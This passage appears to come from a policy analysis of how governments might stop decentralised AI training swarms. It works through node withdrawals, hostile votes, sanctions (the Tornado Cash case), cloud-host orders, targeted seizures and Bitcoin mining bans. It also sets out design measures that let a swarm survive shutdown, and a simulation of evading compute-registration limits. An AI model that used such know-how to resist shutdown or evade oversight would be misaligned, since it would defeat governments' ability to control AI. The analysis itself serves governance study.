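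If every node holds a whole copy of the model, losing 90 per cent of the nodes leaves a slower swarm with the same weights. A swarm divided into stages can lose more than speed, because the departing nodes may hold every replica of some stage. If the outsider owns a share w of the nodes, and the swarm assigns nodes at random to S stages with R replicas each, the chance of this is about

1 − (1 − w^R)^S

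With 20 stages, the results are as follows.

| Outsider's share of nodes | 3 replicas per stage | 10 replicas per stage | 100 replicas per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 15 per cent | Below 0.001 per cent | Practically zero |
| 50 per cent | 93 per cent | 1.9 per cent | Practically zero |
| 80 per cent | Nearly certain | 90 per cent | Practically zero |
| 90 per cent | Nearly certain | Nearly certain | 0.05 per cent |

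A swarm with a hundred replicas of each stage could lose nine tenths of its nodes and almost certainly still hold a complete model. A government could easily afford to supply those nine tenths and then withdraw them, since renting 1,800 machines at $1.21 an hour each would cost about $52,000 a day. The bigger problem is that, until it withdrew them, it would be doing most of the training of a model it wants to stop.

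Swarm designers already plan for departures. Long says a large swarm needs nodes to be able to join and leave without disrupting training, and Pluralis-8B kept training through 607 departures, although these were spread over 40 days. A protocol can also withhold the stake of any node that leaves without notice, but a government would accept that loss. Moving nodes from stages with many nodes to stages with few helps more. So does the payment rule that drove people out, because once the outsider has gone, a fixed payment is split among a tenth as many nodes and each earns ten times as much.

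The best protection against a mass withdrawal is a recent checkpoint, which lets newcomers load the missing stage and resume training after a pause. But a swarm that keeps its weights secret can't store checkpoints freely, because a thief who obtained a complete set of matching stages would have the model. The swarm could encrypt the set and divide the key among many participants, but then enough of them would have to remain to reassemble it. The unextractable model that Long wants is therefore the most vulnerable to a mass withdrawal, since permanently losing a stage would stop both its training and its use.

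### Winning the votes

In Long's design, participants earn ownership in proportion to the computation they contribute, and many of them must agree to changes to the model. He presents this as a safeguard because no single participant can remove the model's safety training. But if ownership carries votes, an outsider who acquires enough of it could vote to end the run.

The number of votes needed depends on how many people bother to vote. Suppose the outsider holds a share a of all votes, a fraction t of the others take part, and all of those oppose the outsider. The outsider wins a simple majority if

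a > t(1 − a), or a > t / (1 + t)

At full turnout this requires half of all votes. If half of the others vote, it requires a third, and if a tenth do, about 9 per cent.

Low voter turnout is a weakness, as in the case of Tornado Cash, a service on the Ethereum blockchain that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Holders of its token, TORN, can vote on some of its features if they first register their tokens. In *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), a US appeals court ruling usually known as Van Loon v. Treasury, Judge Don Willett noted that most holders had never registered theirs.

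In May 2023 an attacker hid code in a Tornado Cash proposal and used it to get a majority of the votes. The attacker could then take tokens that other voters had locked up, but could not change the pools, the programs that mix users' money. Nobody can alter or remove the pools, because the developers gave up control of them in 2020, in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. According to Willett, at least twenty programs became permanently unalterable. Voters can still start new projects and change optional features.

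A swarm could prevent voters from changing its core rules in the same way, but then it couldn't repair them. In December 2026, the Ethereum Foundation urged Tornado Cash users to withdraw their money, Abrams reported in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (2026). The foundation had concluded that today's computers could attack a cryptographic system the service uses, although Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets were safe. Nobody can alter the service's pools to fix the weakness, so users can only withdraw.

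Cryptographic proofs of training carry the same risk. If someone broke a swarm's proof system, forged proofs would pass and bad work could again derail the swarm. A swarm with adjustable rules could switch to another proof system, but one with fixed rules would have to start again under a new protocol. Designers therefore have to choose between adjustable rules, which might let outsiders vote to stop the swarm, and fixed rules, which would keep its own members from fixing it.

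Most swarms would probably have rules that can be changed, but only slowly, by requiring a large majority, a minimum turnout and a waiting period before a decision takes effect. Opponents can use the waiting period to organise, and they don't have to obey the result, because a vote can redirect the swarm's payments but can't make people install new software. The losing side can copy the code and continue as a separate swarm, a split known as a fork.

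A fork also needs the weights. If every node holds a whole copy, one dissenter can preserve them. If the model is split into 20 stages, the dissenters need at least one node in each. If a tenth of the nodes refuse to stop, their chance of holding a complete model is about 1 in 5,000 with 10 replicas per stage, but more than 99.9 per cent with 100. A hostile vote is therefore quite likely to end a small swarm that has no usable checkpoint, but very unlikely to end a large one.

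### Pressure on shared components

Even a swarm without a central operator usually has some parts that everybody relies on. An outsider could block these, buy them, or order their owners to stop providing them.

**Software updates.** A government could order developers to stop maintaining the swarm's software, or to release a version that shuts nodes down. Machines whose owners refused the update would keep running the current version. Losing the developers would harm the swarm more slowly, as bugs and security holes accumulated. The swarm's designers can prepare by requiring several developers in different countries to sign each release, and by having more than one team write compatible software.

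**Peer discovery.** To join, a node has to find the others, often through a known server. If that server disappears, nodes already connected can continue, but the swarm may shrink because it can't replace nodes that leave. Pluralis-8B lost about 15 nodes a day. A swarm of 100 nodes that lost 15 a day and gained none would be empty within a week. However, the 330 nodes that people contributed to Pluralis-8B joined 669 times in total, or about twice each on average. A returning node can use saved addresses to find its former peers. Swarms can also spread the address list across all their nodes or publish it on a blockchain. Kryś and colleagues describe networks in which replacement machines get their instructions from peers, with no central server to remove.

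**Checkpoint storage.** A swarm needs its stored checkpoints to recover from a mass withdrawal, but not to continue a healthy run. Deleting them could therefore stop the swarm if combined with a mass withdrawal, though neither would be enough alone. A swarm with public weights can guard against this by keeping copies with many hosts and using hashes to confirm that they are genuine.

**Verifier nodes.** If SENTINEL's verifiers went offline, training would stop at once. They run on ordinary processors, so they are cheap to replace, but a replacement needs the running averages that show what normal traffic looks like. A swarm that had not saved these might have to repeat the honest-only opening phase in the middle of a run. If each result carried a proof that anyone could check, the swarm would not need special verifiers, and there would be none to take offline.

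**The payment blockchain.** A swarm may use a blockchain to hold stakes and pay its nodes. The computers that add blocks to the chain can leave out the swarm's transactions, as some on Ethereum did with Tornado Cash, but a payment still goes through once any one of them includes it. If nine in ten refused, a payment would wait ten blocks on average, or about two minutes on Ethereum. The payments would stop only if nearly all of the computers refused, and the swarm could then move to another chain.

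Runs so far have been much easier to stop than this, because Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B each depended on a single company for an essential service. Better verification alone would not remove that dependence.

### What sanctions and prosecutions did to Tornado Cash

No government has yet tried to stop an AI swarm. The US campaign against Tornado Cash is the closest well-documented case, because no operator can switch off Tornado Cash's main programs.

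Someone who pays 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) into a Tornado Cash pool receives a secret code that lets them withdraw 100 ether to a different address. The link between the two addresses would be obvious if only one person used the pool, but with thousands of users it is very hard to trace. Middlemen called relayers submit withdrawals for a fee, so the new address doesn't need to hold any traceable money beforehand.

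On 8 August 2022 the U.S. Treasury (2022) sanctioned Tornado Cash, making it illegal for Americans to send money to it, receive money from it or provide it with services. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organisation. Prosecutors later cited more than $1 billion in illicit money, so the larger figure probably includes lawful transactions. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Treasury Sanctions Tornado Cash and Turns Up Heat on Mixers* (2022), this was the first time the Treasury had sanctioned a software protocol that was not an entity.

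Companies reacted within days. GitHub, which hosts software projects, removed the code and suspended developers' accounts. Circle, which issues a digital dollar called USDC, froze the coins held at the listed addresses. The project's website went offline, and companies that connect wallets to Ethereum blocked requests to the pools. Use fell sharply, but people who could reach Ethereum by other routes kept depositing and withdrawing. By 2024 deposits were growing again, although the sanctions were still in force.

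Six users challenged the sanctions, and the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them on 26 November 2024. The law allows the president to block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Judge Willett held that the unalterable programs are not such property because nobody, including the people who wrote them, can own or control them. He called the government's worries about money laundering legitimate but left it to Congress to update the law, which dates from the 1970s. The law firm BCLP, in *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* (2024), linked the outcome to Loper Bright, a Supreme Court decision earlier that year that told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

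The ruling would protect a swarm much less than it protected Tornado Cash, because graphics cards, stakes and tokens all have owners. On the court's reasoning, only a payment program that nobody could alter would escape sanctions, and the government could still sanction the foreign participants who used it. The sanctions law also requires a threat that comes at least in substantial part from abroad, so it would not apply to a swarm whose members were all in the United States.

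Governments also prosecuted the developers. Dutch authorities arrested Alexey Pertsev in August 2022, and in 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to 64 months in prison for money laundering. He appealed. In the United States, a jury convicted Roman Storm in August 2025 of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. *Rule 29 and Rule 33 Motions* (2025), by the advocacy group DeFi Education Fund, explains that the jurors could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and to evade sanctions. Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm* reports that the sanctions charge rests on the claim that he kept operating the service after August 2022.

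Storm faces up to five years in prison on the conviction, and the DeFi Education Fund notes that the judge could delay sentencing until after a second trial. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) dates that trial to 26 April 2027. The two remaining charges carry up to 40 years. In late August 2026 the judge had not ruled on Storm's request for an acquittal. His lawyers have pointed to a Supreme Court decision that the internet provider Cox was not responsible for its customers' music piracy. If courts extend that reasoning to software developers, it will become harder to prosecute the people who write a swarm's code.

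None of this switched the pools off. In November 2026, Barrington reported in *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash* that the hacker had begun sending tens of millions of dollars through Tornado Cash. This was more than four years after the sanctions, and one of the service's founders had already been convicted.

The case supports Long's worry about systems without an operator, but swarms depend more on their participants than Tornado Cash does. Its pools are small programs on Ethereum, which thousands of computers would be running anyway, and they work as well with a hundred users as with a million, except that they offer less privacy. Training a large model takes expensive machines whose owners have to keep paying for electricity. Measures that frighten away most participants could therefore nearly halt a training run, even though they left Tornado Cash working.

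They would also deter some participants more than others. Sanctions put off people who merely want privacy, but matter little to a thief with $270 million to hide. A swarm would similarly lose law-abiding companies first. Those companies own most of the world's data-centre chips, so the swarm would lose much of its potential capacity, but the remaining nodes would belong to the people most determined to continue.

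### Orders to cloud hosts

Many people who join a swarm may rent their machines. A government could order the hosting companies to close their accounts, which would leave the hardware intact and available to other customers. Kryś and colleagues think governments could intervene at the large clusters needed to run a model at scale. Training can also be vulnerable to such orders. If most of the 17 or so contributors to each round of Covenant-72B's training had rented from a few companies, orders to those companies would have crippled the run.

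The host has to know which customers to cut off. It could look at how much data each customer exchanges and with which addresses, but Kryś and colleagues warn that this would be difficult unless cloud companies shared information. INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and participants could vary the interval to disguise the pattern. Kryś and colleagues also find that schemes to identify customers and monitor what they run are being developed too slowly. Customers in an open swarm are easier to find, because an investigator can join it and see some of the other nodes' addresses.

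Swarms can counter orders to hosts by spreading their nodes across hosts and countries, and by limiting how many replicas of a stage one company hosts. Such orders also don't reach graphics cards in private homes. They are therefore more useful against the training of a frontier-sized model than against its use, which a small group could continue on its own machines.

### Does profit keep participants in or drive them out?

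Long argues that participants will be reluctant to abandon a valuable model because they would lose their income. Tornado Cash shows how attractive such income can be. Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company that helped the government build its case against Storm, had itself worked as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022 to earn fees, according to court documents that The Block describes.

But contributors who join for the income may leave if outsiders can reduce it. Long himself writes that people will not contribute to a model with low expected value unless they accept earning nothing. Removing a swarm's token from exchanges would make the token harder to sell, and sanctions would scare off paying customers. When Binance, the largest exchange, announced in late 2023 that it would stop trading TORN, the token lost around half its value. The pools were unaffected because they take ether and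 other established currencies. In a swarm that pays its nodes in its own token, such a fall would directly reduce what nodes earn. The swarm could pay in ether or a digital dollar instead, though Circle's freeze shows that the issuer of a digital dollar can block its use.

A simple calculation shows how far a loss of income would shrink a swarm. If it pays out M dollars an hour, and a node costs c dollars an hour to run, it can support about

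N = M / c

nodes. At $1.21 per node, 2,000 nodes need $2,420 an hour. If the income falls by 90 per cent, the swarm can pay for 200. At first, every node makes a loss. As some leave, the rest receive larger shares, until those that remain break even again. With 20 stages, 200 nodes still make 10 replicas of each. The model survives, but a training run that would have taken three months now takes two and a half years, by which time better models would probably have overtaken it. If income falls by 99 per cent, 20 nodes remain, and the departure of any one of them leaves a gap.

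Legal risk has a similar effect. A 1 per cent chance each year of a $100,000 fine costs a participant $1,000 a year on average, or about 11 cents for each hour a node runs. That adds 9 per cent to the cost of a machine that runs at $1.21 an hour, which could wipe out a small profit. The same fine would add less per machine for a participant with many machines, so it would have to grow with the number of machines to have the same effect.

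Long's argument is therefore stronger for a finished model than for one in training. During training, participants spend money for a share of uncertain future sales, so anything that threatens those sales gives them a reason to stop. Once the model is finished, they need to cover only the much lower cost of running it, which a few customers may be willing to pay. A hostile state or wealthy supporter could also pay the nodes regardless of sales, and economic pressure would then achieve little unless it also reached the sponsor.

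### How the options compare

The table assumes a well-designed swarm with many replicas and no central operator.

| Option | Does it survive exact verification? | What would it stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct work on poor data | Yes, if contributors choose the data | Neither; it slows training |
| Mass withdrawal of capacity | Yes | Neither for long; both if a stage is lost with no usable checkpoint |
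| Winning the votes | Yes | Training, if nearly everyone obeys; otherwise neither |
| Ending or changing software updates | Yes | Neither at first |
| Blocking peer discovery | Yes | Neither, unless nodes have no other way to find each other |
| Deleting stored checkpoints | Yes | Neither on its own; it makes a mass withdrawal harder to repair |
| Taking verifier nodes offline | No, if anyone can check the proofs | Training, until replacements are ready |
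| Blocking payments on the blockchain | Yes | Neither, unless almost all block producers refuse |
| Sanctions on participants and customers | Yes | Possibly large-scale training, but not use |
| Prosecuting developers | Yes | Neither directly |
| Removing the token from exchanges | Yes | Neither; it slows training if the token pays the nodes |
| Orders to cloud hosts | Yes | Training that depends on rented data-centre chips, but not small-scale use |

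## How much of a swarm must be switched off, and for how long

The immediate effect of seizing chips, cutting off electricity or blocking communications is to remove some of a swarm's nodes. Whether the model survives depends on how many nodes are lost, which ones, and how quickly others can replace them. A swarm with enough replicas can lose most of its nodes at random and still hold a complete model, but it can lose the model if an external actor removes a small, well-chosen group at once.

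### Random losses

The arithmetic is the same as for a mass withdrawal. If a model has p stages with d replicas each, and every node drops out independently with probability f, a stage disappears with probability f^d. The chance that every stage survives is

(1 − f^d)^p

With 32 stages and 20 replicas of each, the swarm has 640 nodes, and the results are as follows.

| Share of nodes lost | Average replicas left per stage | Chance that the model survives |
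|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 | 99.997 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 6 | 97.5 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 4 | 69 per cent |
| 90 per cent | 2 | 1.6 per cent |
| 95 per cent | 1 | Less than one in a million |

A government that shut down 70 per cent of the nodes would almost always fail to break the model. It would need to shut down 90 per cent to be nearly sure of success.

Adding replicas raises this range. The next table, again for 32 stages, shows how large a random loss must be to have an even chance of breaking the model.

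| Replicas per stage | Nodes in total | Loss that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96 | 28 per cent |
| 10 | 320 | 68 per cent |
| 20 | 640 | 83 per cent |
| 100 | 3,200 | 96 per cent |

The number of stages matters much less. With 20 replicas per stage, increasing the number of stages from 32 to 320 only lowers the figure from 83 to 74 per cent.

If every node holds the whole model, there is only one stage, and a single surviving node preserves the model. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who evades a registration rule by keeping each node below 16 H100-equivalents. In the simulation, 34 nodes, each holding a full copy of a 160-billion-parameter model, could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP within two years. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding each node, there would still be a 97 per cent chance that at least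 one escaped with the full weights.

For a run on the scale of GPT-5, Rahman's cheapest arrangement has 2,880 nodes working in pairs, with two stages and 1,440 replicas of each. Losing 99 per cent of these nodes at random would have only about a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the model, but the 29 or so nodes left would do about a hundredth of the work. Even though small groups waste less effort, a run planned for two years would probably take a century.

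### Chosen targets

An external actor who knows which nodes hold which stage can break the model by removing far fewer of them. In the 640-node swarm, removing the 20 nodes that hold one stage, about 3 per cent of the total, leaves the model incomplete unless somebody has a saved copy. Losing 20 nodes at random would practically never break the model.

Which stage each node runs may not be secret. Avraham and colleagues describe how nodes in Pluralis-8B announced themselves in a shared directory, under a label that included their stage, because the programs that route text need to know where to send it. Someone trying to switch off a node would still have to trace its directory entry to a building.

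The actor also has to remove every node that holds a given stage. If each attempt has a 95 per cent chance of success, the chance of removing all 20 is only 36 per cent. Targeting five stages at once raises the chance of eliminating at least one to 89 per cent. That takes 100 raids, but they target only 16 per cent of the swarm.

The trainers that carry text between stages are another possible target. Pluralis-8B needed about 745 of them, and its training slowed noticeably around step 52,000 when their number fell. Switching them all off would have stopped the training without damaging the model, but a swarm can replace them cheaply. Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?* reports that in September 2026 a later test run, Pluralis-13B, had nodes pass their results directly to each other instead.

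### Nodes that fail together

Real shutdowns affect whole buildings, grids and countries, so nodes don't drop out independently. This makes little difference if the swarm assigns nodes to stages without regard to location. Suppose a country that hosts 60 per cent of the 640 nodes shuts them all down. The chance that some stage loses all its replicas is about 0.1 per cent, the same as if each node had an independent 60 per cent chance of dropping out.

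Keeping the replicas of one stage close together makes it possible to lose them all at once. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *All is Not Lost*, consider such placement plausible in practice, because the replicas have to synchronise and short distances make that easier. Their example is the discounted machines that cloud companies rent out but can take back. If demand rises in one location, a company may reclaim all of these machines there at the same time. If 32 data centres each hosted one stage, losing any one centre would break the model, however many machines that centre contained.

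When nodes depend on the same infrastructure, the average loss is also a poor guide to whether the model will survive. Suppose 90 per cent of the nodes are on one regional grid, which has an even chance of failing. The model would break about half the time, because a grid failure would almost certainly destroy it. The average loss is only 45 per cent, though, and the model would almost never break if it lost that share of its nodes at random each time.

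Swarms that split the model into stages are limited in how far they can spread. Pluralis-8B admitted only nodes with a round-trip delay of up to 80 milliseconds. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a node at that limit could be at most 8,000 kilometres from the machine that measured the delay. The median contributor, with a delay of 28 milliseconds, was within 2,800 kilometres. A few neighbouring governments might therefore be able to reach most of such a swarm. Whole-copy swarms can spread further. INTELLECT-1, for example, trained across three continents.

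### Replacing lost nodes

The survival formula describes a single moment. Its f should count only the nodes lost since the swarm last had time to replace them, so the speed of a shutdown matters as much as its size.

Suppose an external actor removes 10 per cent of the remaining nodes each day. If nobody joins and the surviving nodes stay in their stages, the 640-node swarm has an even chance of breaking after about 17 days. If newcomers replace the lost nodes every night, the same campaign could continue for a year and remove more than 23,000 nodes with practically no chance of breaking the model.

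Pluralis-8B had a reserve of clients waiting to join. The run had room for about 60 contributors at a time, and 612 different clients tried to join, of which 404 never got in. The rest waited a median of 5.8 hours, mostly because the run was full. However, only tens of clients were active on a typical day, so the reserve could replace machines that left gradually but not thousands of seized ones.

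A newcomer can preserve a stage long before it contributes fully to training. The complete state of a middle stage took up about 11 gigabytes, judging by the data that nodes exchanged. A node with the minimum connection of 200 megabits a second could download that in about seven minutes. It then spent 500 training steps, or roughly seven hours, catching up before its weights counted towards the average.

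It also helps to send newcomers to the stages that need capacity. The coordinating service for Pluralis-8B did this, and each of the five stages open to contributors held between 19.5 and 20.4 per cent of them throughout. *Go With The Flow* (Blagoev, Cox and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs no permanent coordinator. The nodes that hold the training data elect a leader, which regularly ranks the stages by how much of their capacity is in use and sends the most capable newcomer to the busiest stage. When a node crashes, its neighbours reroute the work through other nodes with spare capacity, so they don't have to repeat the whole calculation. In tests with frequent departures and nodes in ten simulated or real locations, the method reduced training time by up to 45 per cent.

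If existing nodes can also switch stages, the swarm can in principle keep a complete model until only 32 nodes remain, one per stage, which is a loss of 95 per cent. But it needs a few minutes between losses to copy the endangered stages. An external actor would therefore have to remove every node holding a particular stage within minutes to break a well-designed swarm. Inspections and seizures spread over weeks would be far too slow.

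### Rebuilding a stage that has gone

If a swarm saves checkpoints, losing a stage only delays its training. Pluralis-8B saved one every 500 steps, so losing a stage would have set training back by at most about seven hours, plus the time to find new nodes. Larger models need more storage, but their stages can save in parallel. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen put the full training state of a model with 70 billion parameters at about 700 gigabytes. Divided among 32 stages, that is 22 gigabytes each, which a node can upload in six minutes at 500 megabits a second.

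Even without a checkpoint, the loss need not be final. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen propose a method called CheckFree that fills the gap with an average of the two neighbouring stages. If stage i has gone, a new node starts with the weights

W_i = (a × W_(i−1) + b × W_(i+1)) / (a + b)

Here a and b are the squared sizes of the neighbours' latest gradients, so the neighbour that is further from fully trained gets more weight. This works because the layers of a language model partly duplicate each other's function. The result is a much better starting point than random numbers, though it differs from the lost stage. Training can continue after about 30 seconds.

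The first and last stages each have only one neighbour. An extended version, CheckFree+, deals with this by sending half of the training text through the first two stages in reverse order, and doing the same with the last two. Each neighbour then learns to do some of the end stage's work, so a copy of the neighbour can replace the end stage if it is lost.

Blagoev and colleagues simulated failures in models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When each stage had a 10 per cent chance of being lost every hour, a model with 500 million parameters took 368 hours to reach the target loss using CheckFree+. It took 622 hours using checkpoints saved roughly every three hours, because each failure sent the whole model back to its last checkpoint. The largest model lost stages at a rate of 16 per cent an hour. Its perplexity (lower means better text prediction) was 17.07 after 30,000 steps, compared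 with 16.07 without failures.

Neither version works if two adjacent stages are lost together. To stop such a swarm, an external actor would have to remove 40 chosen nodes (6 per cent of the total) instead of 20. Random losses also become much less likely to stop it. When 90 per cent of the nodes drop out, the chance of keeping every stage is 1.6 per cent, but the chance of not losing two neighbouring stages is about 66 per cent. In many of these survivable cases the swarm would have to rebuild several stages at once, which is harsher than the tests, whose models had only four or six stages.

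This kind of repair also depends on further training, so it would not restore a finished model to its old quality if the remaining nodes could only run it. It would probably fail in a swarm that protects its weights with random matrices, because neighbouring stages would no longer represent their data in the same way and an average of their weights might be meaningless.

### Switched off or destroyed

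A power cut erases what a node holds in working memory, but not what it has written to disk. If each node regularly saves the weights for its own stage, the whole swarm can lose power for a week and the model will resume when power returns. The saved copies would be slightly out of sync, but Pluralis-8B already had a procedure for bringing stale copies up to date.

These saved copies pose the same dilemma as checkpoints for a swarm with unextractable weights. If nodes keep their current weights only in memory, a simultaneous power cut destroys the model. If they write every version to disk, a power cut may leave matching copies on machines that an outsider can then seize.

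How long a shutdown must last depends on its purpose. A shutdown meant to stop training or use must last as long as anyone wants the model stopped, because saved weights do not expire. Destroying the weights may take only a few minutes, provided the shutdown reaches every copy of a stage and nobody has saved another copy elsewhere.

### Survivors that are too slow

Even if the model remains complete, training can become too slow to be of much use to the people running it. When the 640-node swarm loses 80 per cent of its nodes at random, each stage keeps an average of four of its 20 nodes. Every stage has to process the same text, so the swarm can go no faster than the stage with the fewest nodes. In about 85 per cent of the cases in which the model survives, at least one stage is down to a single node, and training runs at a twentieth of its former speed.

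Moving nodes between stages would raise the training speed to a fifth of normal, so a run with three months left would take 15 months. That delay may be enough for a government that wants time to negotiate or strengthen its defences. The disruption does much less to stop people using a finished model, since one node per stage can still answer requests.

In a mild case of this, one of Pluralis-8B's middle stages lost a large part of its computing power around step 38,000 and held back the whole run until replacements arrived.

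### Tests of large losses

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports the most ambitious published tests, which come from Google. The system divides the chips into groups called learners, each of which trains a whole copy of the model. A central program, the syncer, merges the updates from whichever learners are ready. When a learner fails, the others continue. When the failed learner returns, it copies the current weights from one of them.

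Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so one failed every 26 seconds on average. With eight learners, their system spent 88 per cent of its available computing time on useful work, compared with 58 per cent for a conventional system that reorganises itself after every failure. Some part of their system was training 100 per cent of the time, to the nearest percentage point, compared with 59 per cent for the conventional one. A model with 5 billion parameters averaged 69.8 on text benchmarks with or without these failures.

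Those failures were small, temporary and scattered at random, so they resemble ordinary breakdowns more than a government shutdown. Another of their experiments is more relevant, although it was meant to show that a run can borrow idle chips. The number of learners rose from 4 to 16 for parts of the run and then fell back to 4, a loss of three quarters of the capacity. The 2-billion-parameter model scored about as well as one trained with four learners throughout. A whole-copy swarm can therefore lose most of its capacity without damaging what it has learned. But the syncer is an obvious target, and a swarm without a central operator would need another way to do the syncer's work.

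Stage-based training had a smaller real-world test around step 40,000 of Pluralis-8B, when a large group of contributors left at the same time. The loss rose briefly, then recovered within a few thousand steps, or roughly two days, without anyone intervening. The model was never in danger, because Pluralis kept at least four of its own machines in every stage. The episode is good evidence that training can recover from a sudden departure, but it did not test the loss of an entire stage.

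Machines that stay but work badly may do more harm than machines that leave. In Avraham and colleagues' experiments with a model of about 1 billion parameters, training suffered when fewer than about 85 per cent of nodes successfully joined the averaging. It recovered fully once the swarm removed the failing nodes. Pluralis-8B's nodes shut themselves down if they missed two of three consecutive rounds.

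Pluralis wants training to withstand government action as well as accidents. In its online overview of Agora, the system behind Pluralis-8B, it writes that training should slow down rather than halt if a country suddenly revoked contracts for cloud chips.

### When states cut off Bitcoin miners

Several states have switched off parts of the Bitcoin network. These shutdowns are the closest real parallel to physically shutting down a swarm. Like a swarm, the network has many independent owners and no operator. Bitcoin miners are machines that compete to add the next block of payments to a shared record by making enormous numbers of guesses, and the winner receives new coins.

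The biggest shutdown was in China, which had about 46 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining power in April 2021. Its share was already declining when the government announced a crackdown that June, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. Between May and early July, the network's total computing power fell by about half. It recovered by around the end of the year and then reached a new high.

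The table shows where the mining took place. The April and August figures for the other countries come from Michel Rauchs of the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, and the January figures from Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The middle column is a calculation of what each share would have been if China's machines had stopped and nothing else had changed.

| Country | April 2021 | If China had simply stopped | August 2021 | January 2022 |
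|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46 per cent | 0 | 0 | 21.1 per cent |
| United States | 16.8 per cent | 31 per cent | 35.4 per cent | 37.8 per cent |
| Kazakhstan | 8.2 per cent | 15 per cent | 18.1 per cent | 13.2 per cent |
| Russia | 6.8 per cent | 13 per cent | 11 per cent | 4.7 per cent |

Most of the August increase in the United States' and Kazakhstan's shares would have happened even if no machines had moved, because the miners already there were now part of a smaller total. Two months after the ban, relatively few of the Chinese machines seem to have been running elsewhere. Relocation explains more of the recovery in the months that followed.

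Some miners never left China. The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that China's recorded share of bitcoin mining dropped to zero in July 2021 and was back to about a fifth by the end of the year. The data rely on locations that mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings) pass on, and Chinese miners had probably been connecting through foreign proxies until they felt safe, so the recorded zero was too low. However, false locations can't explain the fall in the network's total power, so most Chinese miners must have stopped for a while. By January 2022 they were back to roughly half their former capacity, despite the ban.

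Forkast reports that Chinese officials tried to find miners by looking for unusual electricity consumption and for internet addresses linked to mining pools, and that some provinces charged miners higher electricity rates. China's anti-corruption agency also warned that some public servants were using state resources to mine.

A much faster shutdown happened in Kazakhstan in January 2022, when the government cut off the internet during mass protests. Mining in the country largely stopped because machines could no longer receive work or send in results. Within hours, the Bitcoin network had lost roughly a tenth of its computing power, most of which came back when the connections did. Later that month, the national grid operator cut off electricity to mining farms because power was short. Kazakhstan's share was lower in January than in August, but this is weak evidence of lasting damage because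 China's reappearance in the data would on its own have reduced it from 18.1 to about 14.3 per cent.

Iran's crackdowns were temporary and had to be repeated. After blackouts in May 2021, President Hassan Rouhani banned cryptocurrency mining until late September, and the government ordered licensed miners to stop again the following winter. Rouhani said that about 85 per cent of mining was unlicensed. An order to licensed miners is easy to enforce, but most of the electricity demand from mining would have continued unless inspectors also found the unlicensed miners.

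A loss on the scale of China's would delay a swarm, but probably not for very long. The 640-node swarm would almost certainly keep a complete model after losing 46 per cent of its nodes, if it had spread its stages across countries. If half its capacity disappeared and then returned steadily over six months, it would lose about six weeks' worth of training. Losing half its capacity permanently would double the remaining training time.

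### Why miners recover more easily

A mining machine needs little communication. It receives a short description of the next block, works alone and reports the occasional success. Its owner can move it to any country with cheap electricity, or hide it behind a foreign proxy, and it will work just as well. A node that holds one stage of a model, however, exchanges data with others continuously. A proxy on another continent could push its delay above the 80 milliseconds allowed for Pluralis-8B, so it would be harder to hide. Nodes that each hold a whole copy of the model and synchronise about every 20 minutes are closer to miners in this respect.

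Miners also lose only time when they are switched off. If every machine in a country is switched off, the payment record is safe on thousands of other computers, and no miner holds a unique part of it. A decentralised AI model, however, can lose a whole stage.

Bitcoin's payments also attract replacement machines automatically. The network adjusts the difficulty of the guessing about every two weeks so that a new block appears every ten minutes on average. When half the machines leave, blocks at first take twice as long, and each remaining miner earns as much as before. Once the difficulty falls to match, each one earns twice as many coins. In July 2021 the network cut the difficulty by about 28 per cent, the largest reduction in its history, which gave miners outside China a strong reason to add machines.

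A swarm that divides a fixed payment among its nodes would offer the same incentive. But if its income comes from customers, a shutdown that makes the model slow or unreliable may drive them away, and earnings per node may not rise. Owners whom the authorities force out of a swarm can also leave for good, because AI chips are useful to many other customers who would rent them. A Bitcoin mining machine can do almost nothing except mine, so after a ban its owner has to move it, hide it or sell it to another miner.

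## Finding, seizing and disabling the chips

An external actor has to find a node's chips before seizing them. Nobody can hide a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips, but a swarm can work without one. Smaller nodes are harder to find, so the chance of finding them depends largely on how small they can be while still training a powerful model. Rahman's simulation of a developer who evades registration also estimates this.

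### How much training small nodes can do

The simulation's registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents per cluster comes from a proposed international agreement. Regulators use satellite images, heat and power readings, internet monitoring and inspections to look for unregistered clusters. The developer is rich and connects the nodes through ordinary broadband, at 100 megabits a second with a 100-millisecond delay.

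The developer also has a deadline, because a very long run will fall behind one that starts later with better chips, better software and more money. The longest run worth starting lasts

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

years, where the three terms are the yearly growth rates (as natural logarithms) of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, that is about four and a half months. Strict regulation would slow progress, so Rahman assumes growth of 6 per cent a year in hardware, 50 per cent in software and 3 per cent in spending, which allows 740 days.

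Dividing the work between nodes wastes some of it. The simulator multiplies the computation the chips perform by an efficiency factor:

η = η_H × η_comp × η_rep × η_act

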